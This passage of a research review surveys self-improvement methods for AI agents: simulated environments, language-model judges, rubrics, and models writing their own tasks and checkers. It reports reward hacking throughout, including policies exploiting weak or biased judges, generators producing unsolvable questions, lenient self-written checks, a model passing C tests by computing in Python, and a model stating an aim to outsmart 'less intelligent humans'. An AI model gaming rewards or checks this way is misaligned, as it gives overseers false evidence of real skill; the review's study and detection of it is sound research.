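An agent trained this way learns the simulator's rules, including the wrong ones. If the simulated shop has a search filter that the real shop lacks, the agent will learn to rely on it and then fail in the real shop. If the simulator treats an unfinished purchase as complete, the agent will learn to exploit the error by stopping early. Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much the simulator's accuracy matters. When they removed its reasoning step, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found more invented facts in the simulated states, and the agents' success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite. An agent can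 unlearn such mistakes if it later trains in the real environment, which may explain why 5,000 real transitions helped so much in ALFWorld.

In *GenEnv* (2025), the simulator learns along with the agent. It gets a higher reward for tasks on which the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target, which keeps the tasks at a useful difficulty. However, the reward depends only on the success rate, so the simulator can get as much reward for an unrealistic task as for a realistic one.

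### Judges of whole tasks

Most commercial games don't give outside programs access to their internal state, so a training program often can't check whether an agent did what it was told. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model as the judge instead. Their agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model proposes tasks, and another watches a video of each attempt and scores it against a rubric from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The team adjusted the rubric until the judge's scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset.

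One test of the loop used ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never played. On a fixed set of tasks, such as putting out a campfire, the agent at first succeeded less than a quarter of the time. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But the judge that supplied the reward also produced these scores, so they are weak evidence of better play.

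A test of progress through the game is more convincing, because whether the agent has built a shelter doesn't depend on the judge. After the agent had practised on tasks chosen by Gemini, the researchers gave it instructions by hand to see how far it would get. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original agent. But it had a strong start, because it had already learned from human gameplay in other games and from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

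The SIMA Team also trained the agent in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds. The agent's scores rose on most tasks in natural scenes too, which suggests that it learned more than the details of the training scenes.

#### A judge that stops learning

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge has to improve along with the agent. Their system uses Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three roles: a generator writes questions with answers, a policy tries to answer the questions, and a judge marks the attempts as right or wrong. All three can search Wikipedia, which gives them a source of facts outside the model.

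The generator's reward is the entropy of the judge's marks on several attempts at a question, which is meant to favor questions that the policy can only sometimes answer. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when half the attempts pass, and falls to 0.47 bits when 90% pass. But a judge that marks at random also passes about half the attempts, so the generator can get as much reward for a question that nobody can answer as for an ideal one.

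When the researchers left out the judge's training, the questions got harder over the first rounds and the policy got better at answering them. By the third round, the generator was writing extremely difficult or unsolvable questions, on which the judge's marks were close to random. The generator earned more reward by exploiting the judge, but the policy had nothing to learn from such questions, and its test accuracy stalled.

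With the judge's training restored, accuracy rose for longer before levelling off. In the third round, Sun and colleagues added questions to the judge's training, each with its true answer and a false one written by GPT-4o-mini. These questions amounted to 1% of the data used to train Search-R1, a rival system. Adding them raised the policy's accuracy further, which suggests the judge's ability had been limiting it.

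It is less clear what tied the judge's marks to correct answers before that. The paper describes the judge's training targets both as marks the judge had given earlier and as results of rule-based verification. If they were the judge's own marks, training could make it more consistent but would add no information about which answers were right.

A fixed judge can still be better than a crude program. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a fixed judge trained a better policy than a program that searched each response for the exact text of the reference answer. The judge more often accepted answers worded differently from the reference.

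#### Anchoring the judge with outcomes

A judge can also learn from tasks that a program can check. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train an agent, its judge and its tasks together. A program scores the whole attempt as +1 or −1, and the judge gives three separate verdicts, also +1 or −1, on every step. The two rewards are:

reward for a step = outcome + average verdict on the step

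reward for a verdict = reward for the step × verdict

Suppose an attempt fails, and the judge approves of one of its steps in two of three verdicts. The average verdict is +0.33, so the step gets a reward of −0.67. The two favourable verdicts also get −0.67 each, and the unfavourable one gets +0.67. Since the average verdict never exceeds 1, the judge can at most cancel the program's outcome. This keeps the judge tied to outside evidence, but a good step in a failed attempt often counts as a bad one.

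The next table shows how much each part contributed. OSWorld is a set of tasks on a desktop computer. The success rates are for tasks outside the range the agents trained on, and the judge's accuracy is its agreement with a stronger model about individual steps.

| What training updates | ALFWorld success (%) | ALFWorld judge accuracy (%) | OSWorld success (%) | OSWorld judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
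| Nothing | 44.9 | 47.0 | 16.1 | 86.0 |
| Agent | 59.3 | 47.0 | 19.8 | 86.0 |
| Agent and judge | 61.8 | 52.4 | 20.0 | 88.7 |
| Agent, judge and tasks | 63.6 | 56.4 | 21.3 | 91.3 |

Around three-quarters of the improvement came from training the agent with a fixed judge and the program's outcomes, and the rest came from updating the judge and the tasks. A language model made tasks harder when the agent succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts and easier when it succeeded in fewer than 20%. On OSWorld, a task with a new goal also needed a new checking script, so the researchers prepared new versions of 47 tasks and their scripts in advance.

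Wang and colleagues also trained an agent using only feedback from a judge that had already been through this process. It did better than an agent trained only on the outcomes of human-written scripts. This suggests that feedback on every step can be more useful than a single verdict on a long attempt, even when the feedback is less accurate. But the judge had learned from the scripts' outcomes, so the result doesn't show that it would have worked without them.

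### Judges that err and rubrics that mislead

For medical advice or creative writing, there may be no outcome to check the judge's scores against. Developers often give the judge a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Training can go wrong if the judge misapplies the rubric or if the rubric leaves out something important.

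In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). To detect the judges' mistakes, they had three frontier models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same responses. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected.

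With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weak judge's mistakes also affected results on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, where the score of the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in a similar way.

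Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or covered the right topic but missed the specific point. For example, a judge might credit a response for naming a drug's dose and side effects when it gives only the dose. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have caused more of the same mistakes rather than new kinds.

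The reward from the weak judge kept rising after quality had peaked, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without using another judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference models' scores peaked. But it only shows whether the policy is still learning the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

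Training with a bad rubric can make responses worse even when the judge is good. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's responses on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

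The likely reason is that a rubric can easily list what a response should contain, but not every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of satisfied criteria about errors and unwanted content fell slightly. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims as training went on.

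Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and each setup had only one training run. The judges without a rubric were also language models, with their own biases. HealthBench scores can't show whether the explanation is right, because 76% of the weight in its rubrics also rewards the presence of something. Still, the loss in overall quality was less than half as large with the strong judge as with the weak one.

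Better rubrics can help too. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when reference answers informed the rubrics and 32.0 when they didn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but scores each training step on a random selection of its criteria. All attempts at a question are scored on the same selection, so they remain comparable. This makes it harder for the policy to earn a high reward with a fixed template, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

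#### Biases that policies discover

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus for certain words, a particular format, blessings or self-praise. They tried each bonus on instruction-following and medical questions.

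The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It learned this fastest when responses with the rewarded feature also tended to be good early in training. In the two slowest cases, the feature was much more common in poor responses, so ordinary learning at first worked against it. Gupta and Joshi report that an agent that audited the training records without access to the judge flagged all six affected runs.

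The damage may not show up on a benchmark graded by another language model. The policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

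Judges that reason before they score may make this problem harder to see. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited judges that did not reason, at every model size. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the stronger judge that the researchers used to measure true quality, but their responses fooled both judges. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

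## Experiments in which the model writes its own tasks and checks

An agent that practises on tasks a program can check doesn't need a judge model, but someone has to supply the tasks. Writing them by hand is slow, and an improving agent keeps needing new ones. Several groups have had the model write its own tasks and the programs that check them. The model could write lenient checks, so each design also relies on evidence the model can't change, such as a program's output or human-written code.

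### Why a fixed set of tasks stops working

GRPO needs both passes and failures in a group of attempts. If the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts includes both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% for a task the policy solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves either 99% or 1% of the time. As training turns tasks the policy solves half the time into tasks it solves reliably, a growing share of the computing time produces no update.

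In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps on a fixed set of environments, and its accuracy on 50 unfamiliar environments stayed near 72%. With their method, EvoEnv, the model kept writing harder tasks for itself. Its average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. When the tasks change during training, the training score is therefore a poor measure of progress.

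### Puzzles about short programs

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves puzzles about Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program might add up the even numbers in a list, so that the input [1, 4, 6] gives 10. The puzzle can be to predict the output, to find an input that gives 10, or to write the program from examples. If the model has to find an input, [2, 8] is also correct, because Python checks only that the output is 10. If it has to write the program, it sees a short description and half of the examples, and Python tests the program on the other half.

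Python computes the outputs, so the model can't supply a wrong answer key. A proposed program only has to run without errors, avoid certain packages and give the same output twice. A program that randomly prints 0 or 1, with equal odds, would pass the last check half the time.

If some attempts to solve the puzzle succeed and others fail, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the share that succeed. Otherwise, it is zero. For example, the reward is 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed and 0.125 if seven do.

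Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Coder only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, the model's average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

Zhao and colleagues contrast Absolute Zero's 15.2-point gain in mathematics with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human-written coding problems. But four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that already averaged 37.0 in mathematics. The other two started from the same Coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so the fairer comparison still favours Absolute Zero. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.4 points in mathematics with Absolute Zero, slightly less than a copy trained on human-written mathematics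 problems. The larger Qwen gains are harder to interpret, because Qwen2.5 models can also improve on these benchmarks with random rewards.

Training the proposer made little difference. Training only the solver lowered the combined average of Qwen2.5-7B from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the step that showed the proposer earlier puzzles and asked it for different ones lowered the average more, to 43.8. Variety may therefore have mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

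### Tasks that come with their own tests

Running a program is enough to check an answer about its output, but a task such as exchanging a customer's water bottle for a glass one needs its own check. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write both the tasks and their checks in four environments: calculation tools, web browsing, a retail service desk and airline bookings. The model first explores the environment, for example by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes an instruction, a function that checks the result, an example solution and three failure cases. A program keeps the task only if the function accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

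Few tasks met these conditions. When Zhou and colleagues asked the model only for an instruction and a checking function, 47.7% of the functions ran. When they also required a solution that passed the check, they could keep 9.5% of the tasks. When they required failure cases as well, they could keep only 5.2%.

One of the researchers then labelled 50 attempts by hand for each version. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, but it also led to more false positives. The requirement favoured lenient functions because they accept almost any solution, and some of them reported success even when the agent did nothing. Adding failure cases eliminated the false positives in the sample. Many false negatives remained, mostly because the instruction left out necessary information, such as which order to return.

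Training on 800 of these tasks raised the model's average success rate on the benchmarks' own tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own attempts, reached 12.9%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where the success rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In airline bookings, it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. On the calculation tasks, training on 800 carefully prepared tasks that resembled the test worked better than using the model's own tasks.

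### Bugs planted in real repositories

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model a collection of code repositories with everything needed to run them, and the model alternated between planting bugs and fixing them.

To plant a bug, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some tests fail. It also removes or weakens tests that expose the bug, since real bugs often survive because no test covers them. When the model has to repair the bug, it sees these test changes in reverse, which show what behaviour to restore. The training program puts the original test files back before scoring a repair, so the model gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the repository's history, where the model could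 look up the original code.

The training program accepts a proposed bug only if it makes enough passing tests fail and the weakened tests hide some of those failures. The program also restores the changed files one at a time. It rejects the proposal if restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, because that file isn't part of the bug.

With s for the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for planting a bug is:

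| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the checks | −1 |
| All repair attempts succeed, or none do | −0.8 |
| Some repair attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8s |

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts and 0.1 for one that it repairs four times. Failed repairs become new tasks because they leave the kind of faulty code a programmer might write by accident.

The trained model scored 10.4 points higher than the original on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It stayed ahead of a copy trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the model never saw during self-play, so the improvement carried over to a different way of stating the task.

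Using new bugs seems to matter, since a copy that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse. The reward for difficulty again made almost no difference; rewarding every bug that passed the checks worked nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy success rate gives the model too little information about what makes a bug hard. The instructions for planting bugs had a clearer effect. Without guidance, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it either to remove large pieces of code or to undo past changes worked best.

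Wei and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no human-written issues or test commands. But people wrote the code that defines correct behaviour, and the training program accepts only test files that were already in the repository. The model finds these tests and works out how to run them, but doesn't have to decide what the software should do. The researchers also warn that a model trained to plant bugs and hide them from tests could be misused.

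### Whole environments

A planted bug is a single task, but an environment in EvoEnv can produce any number of tasks. It is a Python program with three main parts:

- The generator takes a random seed and a difficulty setting, and creates a problem and a reference answer.
- The prompt function describes the problem in words.
- The scorer checks the solver's response.

In one example, the solver has to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. The generator first picks some numbers and uses their sum as the target, so a solution always exists. It then adds other numbers and shuffles the list. If the list is 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and the target is 21, the generator may have started from 8 and 13, but 3, 8 and 10 also work. The scorer therefore checks that the numbers in the response add up to the target and that the response uses none of them more often than it appears in the list, instead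 of comparing the response with the reference answer.

The same model writes environments and solves problems from those already accepted. Each new environment must first pass five layers of automatic checks.

| Layer | What the program checks | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code is valid Python and has the required parts | There is no scorer |
| 2 | Every part runs with several seeds and difficulty settings | The generator crashes on long lists |
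| 3 | The same seed always gives the same problem and answer | The target changes between runs |
| 4 | Different seeds and settings give different problems | Every list is identical |
| 5 | The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or malformed ones, and reading a response doesn't reveal the answer | The scorer accepts any list of numbers |

An environment can pass all five layers and still be wrong. For example, the prompt might require the shortest route while the generator computes one that is short but not necessarily the shortest. The model therefore reviews the code, some sample problems and the scorer's behaviour three times, and a single rejection excludes the environment. These verdicts don't affect the reward for writing environments, so training doesn't directly teach the model to write code that its own reviews will accept.

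Shi and colleagues compared these reviews with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 79 environments that had passed all five layers of automatic checks. GPT-5.4 found bugs in 35 of them. A single review by the smaller model caught only 34% of the faulty environments, but the three-review rule caught 88%. The rule accepted 44 environments, four of which GPT-5.4 considered faulty.

The training program also tests each environment's difficulty by having the model attempt eight problems once each. It accepts the environment only if the model solves at least one but not all of them. This rule excludes environments whose scorers accept or reject everything, but an environment that is wrong only on some problems can still pass. The reward for writing environments is highest when the model's success rate is 30%, because tasks that the model solves half the time at first soon become too easy.

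The program rejects environments whose prompt and code are too similar to earlier ones, and gives a bonus for novelty. It stops using each environment after a while, but may still show it to the model as an example when prompting for new ones.

Starting from 10 environments written by people, Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced 840 accepted environments in 100 training steps. Shi and colleagues counted 45 distinct types among them, though 68% of the new environments involved number theory. The model also became better at writing environments that passed the checks.

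The next table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding. R-Zero trains a model on its own majority answers to problems it writes.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Fixed set of mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Fixed set of hand-written environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
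| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. Both kinds of fixed data made the two stronger models worse, even though the data had reliable checks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to tasks that were too easy or otherwise poorly matched to the model. The fixed sets also contained different tasks from EvoEnv's, so it's unclear how much of EvoEnv's advantage came from adapting the tasks and how much came from their content. Training a fresh model on the finished set of 840 environments would help show this.

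The gains are modest, and they come from 100 steps of training on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The averages are also sensitive to small benchmarks, such as a mathematics competition in which each problem is worth 2.5 points and every model made a single attempt. Without that competition, Nemotron's average gain falls from 2.2 points to 1.5. It is too early to tell whether a model could keep writing useful environments for thousands of steps.

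The rewards for writing environments seem to have mattered more in EvoEnv than in the other two self-play systems. On seven of the benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained an average of 2.4 points with the full method, 0.5 without the reward for valid environments of suitable difficulty, and 0.6 without the novelty bonus. A faulty environment can affect many problems, which may make skill at writing environments more valuable, but the differences are small, so this remains uncertain.

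### Which tasks are easier to check than to solve

Shi and colleagues argue that a model can improve using tasks and checks it writes itself only if there is a solve-verify asymmetry, meaning that the model can write correct checks for problems it can't yet solve reliably.

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding which of 12 numbers add up to a target can mean searching through 4,095 selections, but checking one selection only requires adding up its numbers. The model can get much better at searching without making the check less reliable.

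Other problems are easy to solve with code but hard to reason through in words. A model can write a short program that finds the shortest path through a network, yet make mistakes when it traces the path itself. These problems are hard for the solver only because it can't run code. A language agent with a Python tool could write the same program and solve every instance, so it would soon have nothing left to learn from these environments. Results from EvoEnv may therefore overstate how many useful environments an agent with tools could write for itself.

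This asymmetry differs from the generation-verification gap, which compares a model's answers with its own judgement of them. In EvoEnv, the model uses its judgement to write and review an environment, but the scorer's code doesn't change after that, so later training can't make the scoring more lenient. The policy can still learn to exploit a mistake already in the code.

For many tasks, such as recalling historical dates, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Checking whether an essay is persuasive takes much the same judgement as writing it, and code doesn't make that judgement easier. Shi and colleagues say their results don't extend to open-ended judgement, human preferences, long physical simulations or interactive tool use.

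### Writing checks for existing tasks

In the systems described so far, the model can choose tasks that it knows how to check. An agent in everyday use gets its tasks from other people, and most come without a checking program. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a coding agent can write verifiers for such tasks. The agent sees the task and its starting environment, but no solution or attempts at one.

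The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and compared the generated verifiers with the official ones, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official verdict looked unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half of the attempts are right, κ equals J, which is the share of right attempts that a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Zhang and colleagues counted missing verdicts as errors.

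Veritas gives a coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law and finance, and nine principles for writing good checks. The evidence list matters because an agent's messages can be misleading. If an agent writes that it has cancelled a booking, the verifier should look for the cancellation in the database. The rules cover a task's unstated requirements, such as confirming a refund with the customer before making it.

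| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary scaffolds (κ) | Veritas (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.39 | 0.47 |

All these results use the same model, GLM-5.2, yet ordinary scaffolds scored from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench, so the scaffold had a large effect. But with GPT-5.6-sol, its developer's scaffold beat Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them. The lower scores in the table are probably the better guide to performance on new tasks, because Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench and added the other two benchmarks later.

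The generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Strict verifiers waste tasks but are less likely than lenient ones to reinforce bad behavior. Most of the attempts in the study were constructed, for example by removing one line from a correct solution. Real mistakes may be harder to spot, so the verifiers may do worse in training. Nobody has yet used Veritas verifiers inside a self-improvement loop.

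A model can also learn to write better tests. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and tests for them. The model could then keep improving a program over more than 20 rounds of testing, although it had trained with only three.

### Accepting a program when two versions agree

Independently written programs can check each other when there is no answer key. In *A Self-Improving Agent That Grows Its Own DSL*, Chuang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used this idea to extend an agent that answers questions about business transactions. The agent combines a small set of trusted operations, and the model's weights never change. When questions repeatedly require an operation the agent lacks, such as totaling each buyer's spending, the model writes it.

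The agent writes each new operation twice, the second time without looking at the first version, and both versions must give the same results on every test record. The operation must also satisfy rules that follow from existing operations. For example, the totals for all buyers must add up to the overall total. The agent started with 10 question types and had 336 after two rounds of adding operations.

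To test the method, Chuang and colleagues made 138 faulty variants of 14 accepted operations by changing one part of the code at a time. The method accepted none of them when the second version was independent, even if a model from a different family had written that version. When both versions contained the same bug, comparing them let 129 variants through, but the rules about totals and similar properties reduced this to 10.

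This is stronger evidence than a majority vote on one answer, because the two programs have to agree on many different records. But a model might make mistakes other than small changes to working code. Both versions could misunderstand a question in the same way, and the rules might not reveal it. The method also needs suitable rules. The agent never added the operation that the model requested most often, which finds the most common value in a list, because no rule of this kind applied.

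### What transfers and what people supply

Training on self-written tasks sometimes helps with other kinds of tasks. Absolute Zero's program puzzles improved performance in mathematics, and training on planted bugs helped models fix issues described in ordinary language. Training with EvoEnv raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 65.2% to 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Nemotron gained only half a point on these questions and lost 1.5 points in coding.

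The gains can also be narrow. When Zhou and colleagues trained one model on self-written tasks from all four of their environments, it averaged 23.0%, slightly below the 23.5% for separate models trained on one environment each. The agents had mainly learned details of each environment, such as how to call a particular tool or which customer information to ask for first.

All of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check. The science questions come closest to showing that gains carry over beyond checkable training tasks, since a model that doesn't know the science couldn't write a checker for them. None of the experiments measured medical advice, open-ended writing or other work without a clear answer, so we don't know whether practice on executable tasks would improve such work.

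People also supplied more than the phrase "self-generated tasks" suggests.

| System | What the model writes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs | Python, three kinds of puzzle and the rules for valid programs |
| Self-Challenging agents | Instructions, checks, solutions and failure cases | Tools, databases and example tasks |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs, weakened tests and scripts that run the tests | Working repositories with their code, history and tests |
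| EvoEnv | Generators, prompts and scorers | Ten starting environments, the automatic checks and the limits on difficulty and similarity |

In every case, people also chose a pre-trained model that could already write code and set the rules for accepting tasks. Zhao and colleagues add that someone still has to monitor what the model learns. During training, their Llama model occasionally wrote troubling reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" other machines and "less intelligent humans".

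The material that people supply also limits what a model can learn. Wei and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of Python, but not the knowledge contained in real software projects. Real repositories provide some of that knowledge, and documents could provide knowledge of other subjects. Wei and colleagues cite SPICE, a system in which a model practises on tasks based on a collection of documents and improves more than it does with methods that use no outside material.

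## Changing weights compared with changing prompts, memory or code

Training an agent's weights doesn't remove the evaluation bottleneck, because developers still have to supply a reward, choose which updates to keep and measure the result. But once trained, the model can act without calling a checker, which helps when the checker is slow, expensive or available only for the training tasks. There is also some evidence that training can teach a general skill, whereas a stored rule helps only in the situations it describes.

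### The case for training the weights

The best example is *AREX-2* (AREX Team, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on long records of another agent improving its solutions to programming and machine-learning problems. A scoring program graded each submission, and the agent used the score to decide what to try next. The team kept a record if its best score was high, even if many attempts in it had failed. They trained the model only on the decisions that made progress, so it learned to recover from failures without imitating them.

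The trained model then answered questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. It received no score while it worked and decided for itself whether to accept an answer, refine it or start again. Its accuracy rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 model calls per question to 84.0% with 143. An earlier 122-billion-parameter model from the same team scored more than 12 points lower with a similar number of calls. Both models had trained on the same web-research data, but only the new one had trained on the records of improvement. The new model therefore seems to have learned something from scored tasks that it could use on unscored ones. A stored rule such as "lower the learning rate if training becomes unstable" would not help with a web search.

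However, the team compared its model only with earlier models of 4 and 122 billion parameters, so differences between the starting models could explain part of the gain. Training Qwen3.8-27B on the older data alone would show how much the new records added.

The same project also improved results by changing the scaffold. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the untrained model won medals in 28.8% of competitions. Written advice and more rounds of work raised this to 68.2%, and training raised it to 81.8% with the same advice and number of rounds. The scaffold and extra rounds added 39.4 points, and training added another 13.6. The team did not test the trained model without the advice, so the split might have been different if training had come first. *RSI-Env* (2026) describes an environment for broader comparisons, in which an agent chooses whether to change its model,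 its scaffold or both, and the amount of evaluation feedback varies.

Training can also make a model better at writing prompts. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, used one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to attempt tasks and another, the reflector, to read the attempts and rewrite the first copy's prompt. They trained only the reflector, using GRPO. They then tested it on two types of household task that it had not seen in training. When the reflector read three attempts per round, the success rates were:

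| Task type | Initial prompt (%) | Untrained reflector (%) | Trained reflector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 |
| Find two objects and put them somewhere | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 |

In one case, when the agent was having trouble cooling an object, the reflector's feedback was to look for a fridge, although no training task had involved cooling. This skill did not always carry over to a very different environment. Shalev and colleagues also trained reflectors on simple grid games and tested them on six types of household task. The reflector given five attempts per round beat the untrained model on four types, but the one given three did worse than the untrained model on all six.

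### Training still needs a reward

All of this training relied on evaluation. The AREX Team built a scoring program for every task and kept only tasks whose reference solution ran and scored well above a simple baseline. Shalev and colleagues determined the reward for each new prompt by having the agent repeat the same tasks with it. This requires an environment that can be reset and can score the result. Their reflector still used scores after training, because every record it read showed whether the attempt had succeeded.

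Once a loop has accepted a line of advice, the agent can follow it on new tasks without calling the checker, just as it can act without the checker after a weight update. The advantage of training is in what the agent can learn.

In *Terminal-RSI*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on command-line tasks whose checking programs it could not alter. They alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning, the model turned a successful attempt into a plan and carried out the task again from the start. The researchers then trained it on the new attempts that passed the checker and did not leak private information. After two rounds of each method, the model's average success rate on four versions of Terminal-Bench had risen from 20.7% to 50.6%.

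Even with protected checkers, it was hard to design a good reward. The first reward counted the checks an attempt passed and divided by a fixed number for each type of task. When the researchers examined 4,352 attempts, they found that failed attempts had earned half of the total reward. Of these, 48 had passed every individual check but failed the final test. For the last stage, they used a new formula:

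reward = S + P / (P + D)

S is 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise, P is the number of checks passed, and D is a constant for each type of task. The fraction is always below 1, so a failure can never earn as much as a success. If D is 20, an attempt that passes 20 checks earns 0.5 if it fails and 1.5 if it succeeds. On the same 4,352 attempts, the new reward reduced the failures' share of the total reward to 29%. The researchers changed the learning rate at the same time, so we don't know how much the new reward improved the model.

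The trained model could still exploit gaps in the checks. One task called for a program in Rust and C that evaluates mathematical expressions. In one attempt, the model passed every test with a program that did the calculations in Python and used the C code only for a connection test. The checker compared outputs, so it did not detect that the calculations were done in Python.

### Deciding which updates to keep

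Developers who train an agent's weights still have to decide when to stop training and which saved version to use. Yang and colleagues found that 15 more steps of their first reinforcement-learning stage lowered success on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 16.7% to 11.1%, while success on version 2.1 rose slightly. In the final stage, two more steps lowered scores by 2.4 to 3.0 points on three of the four benchmarks. They discarded these later versions, which they could do only because they had measured complete successes on several benchmarks.

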